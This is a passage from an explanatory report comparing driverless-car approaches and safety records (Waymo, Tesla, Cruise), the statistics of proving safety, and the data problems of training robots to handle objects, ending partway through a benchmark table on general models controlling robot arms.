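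### Waymo's approach and Tesla's

Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar together, so that one type of sensor can compensate for another's weaknesses. It also makes a detailed map of an area in advance. The map helps when visibility is poor and leaves more computing power for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign. It is only one of several inputs, because roads change.

Tesla has taken a very different approach. Its cars use cameras without lidar, and they don't need a detailed survey of a street before driving on it. In 2025 the company described an end-to-end design, in which a single network takes in camera video, the route and the car's own motion, and outputs steering and acceleration. Tesla trains the network largely on recordings from its customers' cars, and has also built a learned simulator that generates what the cameras would see after each action. It has presented this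 work mostly in talks and posts, with less technical detail than Waymo's scaling study provides.

Both approaches have reasonable arguments. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, and millions of customers drive in more places and more kinds of weather than any test fleet, so they come across more rare events. An end-to-end network also has no hand-designed interfaces between its parts where information can get lost. But cameras that share a weakness, such as glare or fog, may all fail at once, and it is hard to find out why an end-to-end network chose a particular path. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car on the road cannot try again.

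Waymo has also criticised the approach of improving a driver-assistance system, which a person supervises, until it can drive alone, calling this a "false summit". The criticism is aimed at its competitors, but Waymo's own design is closer to theirs than this suggests. During training, corrections can pass through Waymo's whole network. Waymo adds an explicit list of objects, lanes and signals in the middle of the network, which other software can check. Because the two companies differ in sensors, maps, models and data, a better safety record for one of them would not show which of these choices was responsible.

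### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Fatal crashes are rare, and this makes them hard to count as well as hard to learn from. Suppose that human driving leads to r deaths per mile, and that a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly. If deaths occur independently of each other, the chance that the fleet drives n miles without any is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the fleet is no deadlier than people, a tester needs enough death-free miles to push that chance down to 5%:

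e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, applied this to American roads, where the rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to drive that far. Paddock told GlobalSpec, an engineering news site, that no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles autonomously when the study appeared.

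That is the most favourable case. If the fleet has a single death, the tester needs about 435 million miles by the same reasoning. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within a fifth would require nearly a hundred deaths, or almost 9 billion miles at the human rate. For the hardest comparisons, Kalra and Paddock put the distance at hundreds of billions of miles. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone before releasing their cars.

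Frequent events take far fewer miles to measure than rare ones. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Thomas 2016), an exchange among safety engineers, Peter Bishop read off the study's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough for crashes of all kinds. Martyn Thomas added the condition that the cars must meet the same range of situations as the human drivers, and equally often. A million sunny miles on wide suburban roads are little evidence of how a car will handle a narrow street in the rain. The calculation also holds only if the system stays the same throughout, but developers keep changing the software. Strictly speaking, each new version has to be tested afresh, although nobody would discard everything learned from the last one.

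By August 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver. At the 2016 fatality rate, American drivers would have had about two fatalities in 200 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. Studies of driverless services therefore rely mostly on injuries and less serious crashes.

### Why plentiful data can still fall short

At the death rate for human drivers, the 5.6 million miles of training data in Waymo's scaling study would contain about 0.06 deaths, so most likely none. The recordings include many examples of lane following but may have none of the last two seconds before a fatal collision. Collecting more of the same data is inefficient, because nearly all of each additional million miles will also be routine. Baniodeh and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on 30,000 hours of driving, in which raising the share of unusual scenes improved performance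 significantly.

Each kind of unusual scene may be very rare, but there are a great many kinds. If a thousand different situations, such as a horse loose on a slip road, each come up once in 10 million miles, a car will meet one of them about every 10,000 miles, which is less than a typical American drives in a year. A large robotaxi fleet will meet them constantly. Waymo writes that its cars deal with one-in-a-million events every week. So although driving produces plenty of data overall, there is little data on many of the situations that decide whether it is safe.

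One response is to drive in fewer places. Every driverless service has an operating domain, meaning the places, roads, weather and speeds in which the system is designed to work. A company can begin with the mapped streets of one warm city and leave out snow, mountain passes and, at first, freeways. This removes many rare cases, and the fleet encounters the remaining ones more often because it covers the same streets repeatedly. The method resembles the factory's fenced cell, although the taxi company mainly selects a suitable environment instead of rebuilding one. It has a similar drawback, since each extension of the domain brings in situations that the earlier miles did not cover. Any claim that computers can drive therefore needs to specify where and in what conditions.

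The other response is to create the missing cases. Engineers can alter a real recording, for instance to make a car cut across three lanes, and let the system practise on the result. Newer simulators can generate the scene itself. In February 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which produces artificial camera and lidar data. One demonstration begins with a real encounter with a vehicle going the wrong way and continues with generated images as the Waymo car gets out of its path. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the system builds on a general model trained on a huge variety of videos, which lets Waymo create situations its fleet has never encountered.

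Realism is hardest to confirm in those situations. Engineers can compare a simulated lane change with thousands of real ones, but they have little or nothing to compare with an event that no car has recorded. Simulated drivers that learned their behaviour from ordinary traffic may also react too calmly in an emergency. Waymo presents the Critic as a way to stop the driving software from "grading its own homework", but it built the driver, the simulator and the Critic on the same underlying model, so all three could share a blind spot. Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace miles on real roads with the software fully in charge.

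## Driving: the record of driverless services

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo publishes this mileage voluntarily. Researchers can combine it with the crash reports that every operator has to file with the federal government to compare the cars with human drivers.

### Where the cars operate

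Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and has since expanded much faster. It reached 14 cities when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The company doesn't publish its fleet size, but Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) add up to at least 3,800 cars, including more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. Dallas has about 100, and the newest cities have a few dozen each. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five of its service areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

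The best figures on use come from California, where a state commission collects them. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, about 51,000 a day and 50% more than a year earlier. But 47.9% of the miles driven in the third quarter were without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Taxis have to drive some empty miles to reach their next customers. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may also have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing to open new territory.

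Other companies are further behind or publish less:

- **Tesla** began selling rides in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began sending out some of its Austin cars without one. When it extended the service to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2025, it put an employee in the driver's seat.
- **Zoox**, which Amazon owns, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and began carrying riders in San Francisco later that year. Its vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, and no employee rides along.
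- **Baidu**, the largest Chinese operator, reported about 250,000 rides a week in October 2025 with no staff in the car. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run cars without staff on board, Pony.ai in several Chinese cities and WeRide in Abu Dhabi as well.

### What remote staff do

All these companies have people monitoring their cars remotely. When a Waymo car encounters something it cannot interpret, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, it can send a question to a remote worker, who looks at the camera images and answers. The software still does the driving. The federal crash database records this kind of help under the same heading as remote operation, in which a person steers the car from a desk.

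Hubbard counts 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter at which Waymo's remote team helped a car. This is about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, although the cars drove more. Even with this much help, a taxi company could save most of the labour, because one worker can help many cars.

Driverless cars also need people on the spot. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the crash reports of all American operators and found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, against 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage doesn't explain the difference, because the automated car is usually the one that gets hit, often while stationary. Operators tow any car that can no longer drive itself, even if a person could have driven it home.

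### How the crash rates compare

The main difficulty in comparing crash rates is that people don't report most of their small accidents, whereas until 2025 a driverless company had to report almost any contact. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body that American insurers fund, spent much of their effort on this problem. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 977 incidents that operators had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They then:

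1. removed about a quarter, because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or nothing had really crashed;
2. read the written account of each remaining incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, which left 159, including the doubtful cases;
3. selected the 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver, since only Waymo publishes its mileage;
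4. divided these by Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles, and compared the result with police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas, leaving out freeways.

A ratio of 1 in the table would mean Waymo's cars were in as many crashes per mile as human drivers. The last column gives the range compatible with the data at 95% confidence.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
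|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Running into the car in front | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall 68% reduction in crashes is very unlikely to be due to chance. The figures for pedestrians and cyclists could be due to chance because they are based on so few crashes. The ratio of 1.19 for cyclists comes from three crashes, so Waymo could be much safer or much more dangerous around bicycles.

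Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times as many miles. It uses the method of a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles that Waymo's researchers published in 2025. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, that study found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. In similar figures that run to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. Its cars were in 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected for human drivers over the same distance, and in 7 that injured a pedestrian, compared with 93. If one accepts Waymo's benchmark, the larger sample mostly settles the question about cyclists that the IIHS figures left open.

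The percentages for serious crashes correspond to about 3 crashes for Waymo, against 58 expected from human drivers. If the benchmark is exactly right, the usual formula for counts of rare events gives a true reduction between 85% and 99%. For crashes with any injury, the range is 79% to 85%, based on about 183 crashes for Waymo and a benchmark of about 1,024. These ranges account only for chance, and the choice of benchmark can affect the estimate more than chance does.

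Estimates of the human crash rate in San Francisco differ widely. Waymo puts it at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives most weight to the dense streets where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure has no such allowance and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places that Waymo didn't serve at the time. Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they greatly raise the human rate. A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own count of its injury crashes in all five areas, 0.67 per million miles, with the lower IIHS benchmark for human drivers, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still about 55% lower. There is therefore little doubt that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, though how many fewer is uncertain.

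The types of crash support the same conclusion. Jang compared the share of crashes of each type, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. In rear-end crashes of some severity, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas the two are equally common for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share than they do for human drivers. The latter type includes the left turn that Levy and Murnane chose as their example of what computers could not do.

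Jang used a language model to read the accounts, but it agreed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed this. The operators write these accounts, and the model tended to adopt their framing. Jang therefore based the rear-end result on the contact points. The IIHS researchers judged who hit whom from the accounts, so their figure for running into the car in front may be somewhat too favourable.

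### Deaths, other roads and other companies

None of this shows that driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance at the rate in their data. At the same rate, they would have about six in 271 million miles. (This rate counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever caused it, so it is higher than a count of deaths would give.) Crashes in which the driverless car played almost no part can distort a total that small. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died.

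Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to judge its effect on deaths. It points to a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many deaths, but Waymo chose the method and built the simulated driver. In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has long studied the safety of self-driving vehicles, said that "no one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet".

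The comparisons also leave out freeways, where Waymo has still driven few miles, and the five areas they cover get hardly any snow, though Denver will provide evidence on that. The results also don't apply to other companies. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ran driverless taxis until October 2023. Teoh and colleagues judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to tell the police about, compared with 18% of Waymo's. They could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise because it did not publish how many miles its taxis drove.

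### Objections to the human benchmark

Critics mostly accept the counts but question Waymo's comparison with the average for human drivers, which includes people who are drunk, asleep or looking at a phone. Streetsblog USA (2026), a news site that campaigns for safer streets, called this standard far too low. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains that Koopman wants to compare the cars with a "careful and competent" driver. Waymo does use a stricter standard in its own testing, an imaginary driver who is sober and always watching the road. The company says it cannot calculate a crash rate for such a driver on real roads, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

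The comparison with the average driver is useful for predicting how a city's injuries would change if Waymo replaced its current drivers. Someone deciding whether to take a Waymo or drive home sober needs the comparison with a careful driver, for which the evidence is much weaker. Waymo also compared its insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of people driving recent cars, who have fewer accidents than average. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims, but drivers of recent cars are still, as a group, far from consistently careful.

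Driverless taxis can also naturally be compared with professional drivers. A group called Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars, but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Serious crashes are rare enough that a few cases can change the result, which also depends on how "serious" is defined. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report confirms it, and marks it "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

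A stronger objection is that driverless cars are often empty, while every human-driven car has someone in it who can get hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang found some injury in 28% of driverless crashes, against 66% of human ones. The share was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This shows that empty cars cannot explain most of the reduction, although they probably explain part of the reduction in injuries.

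For years, Waymo itself produced most of these analyses. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defended the results but conceded that outside analyses would be more credible, and added that the data were open to anyone. The later IIHS study is an outside analysis, though it too relies on the mileage that Waymo reports.

### Three failures

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which braked but struck her. The taxi's software mistook the impact for a blow from the side and pulled over to the edge of the road, as it was designed to do after a minor collision. Moving out of traffic is usually sensible, but in this case it dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled its 950 cars and changed the software to keep them stationary after such a crash. The company had not fully reported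 the dragging to the federal regulator, and California suspended its permits. Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus and then drove around the front of it while children were getting off. By late November, the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses that school year, several of them after Waymo had updated its software. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to install another update. The district reported more cases afterwards, and federal investigators opened an inquiry in January 2026.

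The law in this case is about as close to a written procedure as driving gets. To follow it, a driverless car must still detect the school bus's lights and sign from an awkward angle and recognise that it must not drive around the bus as it would a parked lorry. Good human drivers usually go around stopped vehicles, so a system that learns from them needs enough examples of the exception. The violations continued after the first update, so the problem evidently was not a single missing rule.

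On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo cars came to a halt at intersections around the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the cars got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car would first send a request for a remote worker to confirm the situation. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up, and cars waited in the road for a reply while traffic built up behind them. Waymo suspended the service that evening. It then gave the cars information about power cuts in their area so that they could cross more readily and send fewer requests.

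Waymo's system could handle a single dark signal, which is uncommon. The blackout was hard because thousands of these cases happened at once, and the remote staff who usually help with rare cases couldn't keep up. Human drivers don't have this weakness because they don't all depend on the same office, but they also don't share updates, whereas Waymo could change every car within days.

Other problems have led Waymo to withdraw its cars temporarily. In 2026 it suspended service in Atlanta because of flooded roads, according to Claims Journal, and it stopped using freeways for more than two months before returning to them at the end of July. Limiting where and when the cars drive is a safe response, but it makes the service least dependable in the conditions that cause trouble.

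### Forecasts and what happened

Most of the hopeful forecasts were years too early. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. It took eight years, and the service was then available only in part of Phoenix. In March 2018 Waymo announced that it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars over the following years, enough for a million trips a day. In September 2026 it had about 4,000 cars of all kinds and gave about 51,000 rides a day in California, its largest market. Elon Musk predicted in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in 2025, with an employee in the car. Recent growth has also been slower than some people expected when they extrapolated from earlier growth. In 2025 eWeek noted that Waymo's weekly rides had risen from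 10,000 to 250,000 in two years and could well reach a million by early 2026. By the middle of 2026 they had passed 500,000, according to the industry group NetChoice.

The sceptics, by contrast, expected progress to be slower than it was. Six years after Levy and Murnane had presented the left turn as beyond computers, Google announced that its cars were driving themselves on public roads, including city streets. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was more careful than most, predicted in January 2018 that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let people choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo was offering such a service in San Francisco by 2024, though one could argue that it doesn't count because remote staff help the cars.

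Waymo took eleven years to get from its first experiments to a public service in one metropolitan area, and three more to reach two others, although many of the optimists had assumed that driving, once solved in one place, would be solved everywhere. It then added about eleven areas in the next three years, so much of what the system learned in one city must have carried over to the next. The work has been extremely expensive, and investors put another $16 billion into the company in February 2026 alone. Although nobody has yet written down how to drive, Waymo's cars now injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the streets where it operates.

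## Robot manipulation: handling objects with little training data

Researchers who want robots to handle objects, which they call manipulation, have had to produce most of their training examples themselves. A company that wants to teach a computer to drive can record how people move a car's steering wheel and pedals, but people who fold laundry, pack boxes or wash dishes leave no such record.

### Why a shirt is hard to fold

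Cloth can bunch up in countless ways, whereas a wooden block can lie on only six sides. Rodney Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* takes this comparison from his colleague Benjie Holson. When a two-armed robot handles a crumpled shirt, a camera shows only the top layer, and every pull changes the shirt's shape, so the robot cannot plan all its movements in advance and carry them out without checking the shirt again.

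Forces are another difficulty. Two fingers hold an object up by friction. If each finger presses with force N, and μ measures how much the surfaces resist sliding, the fingers can support a weight W only if

2μN ≥ W, so N ≥ W / 2μ

An egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If two fingers hold it and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger has to press with at least 0.6 newtons. If the shell is wet and the coefficient drops to 0.1, each has to press with at least 3 newtons. Pressing much harder cracks the egg. A camera doesn't show the friction or how hard the fingers are pressing. People manage because they feel an object begin to slip and tighten their grip. With a shirt, the fingers need to pinch one layer of fabric rather than two, which is much easier to feel than to see.

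The instruction "fold the shirt" doesn't specify where the sleeves go, how wide the result should be or whether a creased collar matters. Researchers can write down a goal for simpler items. For a robot test described later in this section, *Learning from Physical Experience* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a towel as folded if one half covered the other, with the corners and side hems together. However, a person had to look at each towel to decide whether it met this definition.

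Towels and T-shirts are among the easier things for a robot to handle. Holson points out that a robot can fold them just by opening and closing its grippers, that it can see whether it has hold of the cloth, and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. His harder test, which he thinks any eight-year-old can pass, is to hang up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out and to fasten at least one button.

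### What a robot learns from

The most common way to produce examples is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records what happens. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains how such a recording becomes training data. An example from one moment of a towel-folding session might contain:

- the images from the robot's cameras, which often include one on each wrist;
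- the state of the robot, meaning the angle of each joint and how far each gripper is open;
- the instruction, such as "fold the towel in half";
- the movement that the operator made next, for instance as a new set of joint angles.

The model, which engineers call a vision-language-action model, learns by imitation to predict the movement from the images, the state and the instruction. It is usually built from a model already trained on pictures and text, so it doesn't have to learn what a towel is from robot recordings. According to Holson, people typically teach a robot one task by repeating an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. If the computer takes 25 readings a second, a 30-second recording yields 750 examples, though neighbouring ones are almost identical.

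Simple copying has a flaw. If half the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a model that predicts the average movement will knock the cup over. Many recent models avoid this by starting from a random movement and correcting it step by step. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *T-Rex*, used such a method, called flow matching. During training, the program blends a recorded movement A with random noise ε:

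x = (1 − τ)A + τε

Here τ runs from 0 (the pure recording) to 1 (pure noise). The model receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict the difference ε − A. On the robot, the software starts with pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted difference in each of ten steps, which produces one definite path around the cup.

### Where the examples come from

Teleoperation produces the data best suited to the robot, since every recorded movement is one that this robot can make, but it is expensive. Each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and at least an hour of a person's. Potter describes large halls where people do nothing but steer robots through tasks. The operators usually can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes their movements clumsy, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful. Robots are getting cheaper, however. *Zero-Shot to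 New Robots* (Dream Labs, 2026) puts the price of a capable pair of arms at as little as $2,000, so the operator's wages will soon be the main cost if they aren't already.

A robot can also learn from its own attempts, which suit that robot and include failures from which it can learn what to avoid. But if the task is folding a shirt, somebody has to score each attempt and crumple the shirt again before the next one. A real robot does not easily meet any of the conditions for practice that Andrej Karpathy listed, because it is slow, hard to reset and hard to score automatically. A robot that made one attempt a minute, day and night, would need almost two years to make a million attempts.

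Film of people at work is plentiful and cheap. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, a *Science Robotics* editorial, Goldberg (2025) estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. But such film is poorly suited to training robots, because a flat picture doesn't give precise positions in three dimensions, a human hand differs from a gripper, and film doesn't record forces. Companies therefore pay people to wear cameras while they work, which gives a view closer to the robot's own. Tesla's workers wear a helmet and backpack with five cameras. Software can also infer some of the missing information. Engineers at the chipmaker Nvidia trained a separate network for their open model *GR00T N1* (2025) to infer movement from changes in the picture, then treated the people in the videos as one more kind of robot.

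Once somebody has built a simulator, it is the easiest source of training data, because thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. Simulation works well for drones, walking and even backflips, but Goldberg, who works on robot grasping at Berkeley, calls it notoriously unreliable for handling objects. The result depends on tiny deformations and on friction that changes with microscopic features of a surface, and nobody can measure these well enough to simulate them. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

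### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial contains the best-known estimate of how far behind robotics is. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of teleoperation data that anyone had reported by August 2025 came to about one year, and a team with many robots had collected it in a little under a year. Dividing one by the other gives

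100,000 years of data ÷ 1 year of data per year = 100,000 years

The figure for language models is about right. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read roughly 175 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a year, or 17.5 trillion in 100,000 years. Potter puts the largest training sets at tens of trillions of tokens. But GPT-3, the basis for the first ChatGPT, was trained on only about 300 billion, or about 1,700 years of reading.

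The division also assumes a constant rate of collection. If the amount collected doubled every year, the total would pass 100,000 years of data in the seventeenth year. The estimate is an argument that teleoperation at its 2025 pace could not collect enough data alone. Goldberg doesn't treat it as a forecast, and expects general-purpose robots to become common eventually.

The weakest point of the editorial's argument is its comparison with language models, since nobody knows whether a robot needs as many hours of data. Systems with a narrower job have needed far fewer. Waymo's study of how driving models improve with data used 447,000 hours of recordings, or about 51 years. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, collected 22 years of data from parcel-sorting robots in four years of commercial work. That is more than twenty times the largest teleoperation dataset in the editorial, but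 almost all of it shows robots moving parcels.

Goldberg recommends that more companies start with one task in which the objects vary but the surroundings don't. They would use conventional engineering, such as geometric calculations of how to move an arm, to make the robot reliable enough to sell. They would then collect data from the robots while earning money from them, and move on to similar tasks. Ordinary factory robots are numerous but provide little useful data, because they repeat the same few movements and their owners save little of the data.

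### The sense of touch

Brooks thinks most companies are collecting the wrong data, however much of it they get. His evidence includes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When she tries again with her fingertips anaesthetised, she can still see the matches and feel the forces in her muscles, but she fails several times to pick one up, fumbles it into position, and takes about four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 of them in each fingertip.

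The essay also explains why touch is harder to learn from than sound, pictures or text. Machine learning succeeded with those three after engineers had spent decades developing ways to record and transmit them for human use. Telephone signals and digital photographs, for example, keep what people need to understand speech or recognise a scene. Touch has no comparable format, so nobody knows what a recording should keep. Figure and Tesla, two of the best-known makers of humanoid robots, had both announced that they would train mainly on video. Brooks called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades, and predicted that even minimally dexterous ones were more than ten years from profitable use. He has a competing interest, as his own company sells wheeled robots to warehouses.

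Researchers have since begun to collect touch data. *TactiDex* (2026) contains over 700 recordings of people and robots handling 49 everyday objects, including eggs and a wok with its lid. For the larger T-Rex dataset, Niu and colleagues at Berkeley, Nvidia and other institutions recorded 100 hours of teleoperation with a pair of five-fingered hands that measure the force on each fingertip and how its surface deforms. They combined 22 basic actions with more than 200 objects instead of recording a few tasks many times.

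Their model trained first on 22,889 hours of film from head-mounted cameras, predicting how the arms and hands would move. It then trained on the 100 hours of robot data with touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each test task. Touch has to be much faster than vision to be useful, so the model splits the ten steps of its flow-matching method into two groups. The first six steps use the camera images to make a rough plan for the next 16 movements. The model repeats the last four steps after every fourth movement, using the latest touch readings, without processing the images again.

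Niu and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, running 16 trials of each with the objects in random positions. The scores include partial credit for tasks with several stages.

| Model | Average score | Turn a page | Move an egg | Open a lock | Screw in a bulb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Rex | 65% | 96% | 75% | 47% | 35% |
| EgoScale, pretrained on film, without touch | 35% | 68% | 44% | 19% | 18% |
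| π0.5, a widely used robot model, without touch | 17% | 36% | 17% | 5% | 11% |
| π0.5 with touch readings added | 6% | 8% | 9% | 2% | 0% |

These results support Brooks's claim that touch is valuable, but not his claim that film is useless. EgoScale, with no touch at all, did far better than Tactile-VLA, which had touch readings but much less pretraining and averaged 15%. Adding touch to π0.5 made it worse, probably because a hundred demonstrations are too few to learn what a new kind of signal means. The comparison between T-Rex and EgoScale doesn't isolate the effect of touch, because T-Rex also had 100 additional hours of robot data, whereas the researchers adapted EgoScale with only the demonstrations for each task. T-Rex still failed at most of its attempts to screw in a bulb.

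### Whether robots will follow language models

Yuke Zhu, who leads a robotics team at Nvidia and is one of the T-Rex researchers, gave the most optimistic evidence for training robots on video in a June 2026 talk. *UT Austin朱玉可：人形机器人的数据困局怎么破？* (陈, 2026), a Chinese account of the talk, reports that EgoScale's performance improved almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of the hours of training video, from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Less than 1% of the data came from real robots.

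On a logarithmic line, each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor. If twenty times as much film produced a certain improvement, the next improvement of the same size would need 400,000 hours, or about 46 years of film. That is expensive but possible, and far less than 100,000 years. No one knows whether the line continues that far. Zhu also claimed that artificial recordings from a video-generating model were almost as useful for training as real ones. This would matter more than any amount of film, but the account includes no figures for it. Zhu acknowledged that no one had yet found the final recipe.

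Kyle Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that robots will go through the same stages as language models. Those models first imitated huge amounts of unsorted web text, then smaller amounts of carefully chosen text, and finally improved through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. He places robot learning between the first two stages. Its researchers know much more than the builders of early language models did, but they have no equivalent of the web to start from.

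Vedder argues that imitation alone won't make robots reliable, just as it didn't make chatbots reliable, because a model that copies people learns what usually comes next but not what its own actions cause. People can correct a robot's mistakes and add the corrections to its training data, but they can't do this for every new task. Vedder is confident that the answer is to copy real scenes into a conventional physics simulator, let the robot practise there by reinforcement learning, and transfer what it learns to the real robot.

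This plan requires a simulation accurate enough for fingers and cloth, which Goldberg considers an unsolved problem. Nvidia has shown that the approach works for whole-body movement. Zhu's team trained a humanoid controller called SONIC to follow recorded human motions, using 10,700 hours of motion capture and the equivalent of thousands of years of simulated practice. But walking and balancing involve far simpler contacts than buttoning a shirt, so SONIC provides little evidence either way about whether fingers and cloth can be simulated accurately enough.

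Several companies say that their robots already need few or no examples of a new task. Skild AI says that teaching a robot usually takes days of teleoperation for each task, and offers a method that needs only one or a few examples. In August 2026 another start-up, Generalist AI, announced that its model GEN-1.5 could perform a task after a single demonstration, without retraining. But IoT Tech News (2026) notes that the model's success rates were modest and the tasks short and simple.

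Dream Labs makes a stronger claim, that its Dream-1 model, released in October 2026, can control robots it wasn't trained on, doing new tasks in new places. The company's video clips, filmed at its own laboratory and a dozen partner sites, include one of a robot folding a long-sleeved shirt. The company selected the clips and sped them up to four or eight times normal speed. Each clip shows that the robot succeeded at least once, but viewers can't tell how many times it failed first.

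### A general model at the controls

Until recently, a language model could at most plan a robot's work, while a specialised model controlled the movements. In July 2026 Anthropic tested general models on several ways of controlling robots, from setting the force of each motor to writing or training a separate controller. When the models moved a simulated arm directly, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of 40 tasks. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at this.

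Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested Astra on the 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, with 50 trials of each. At every turn, Astra received three camera images and the positions of both arms, and replied with a target position for one or both grippers. Ordinary software with no learned skill then calculated the joint angles needed to reach it. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of the 2,100 trials, slightly more than the best of the 40 robot models on the public ranking. GPT-5.5, using the same software, succeeded in 0.9%.

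| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5, the best robot model overall |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation, partly in altered scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
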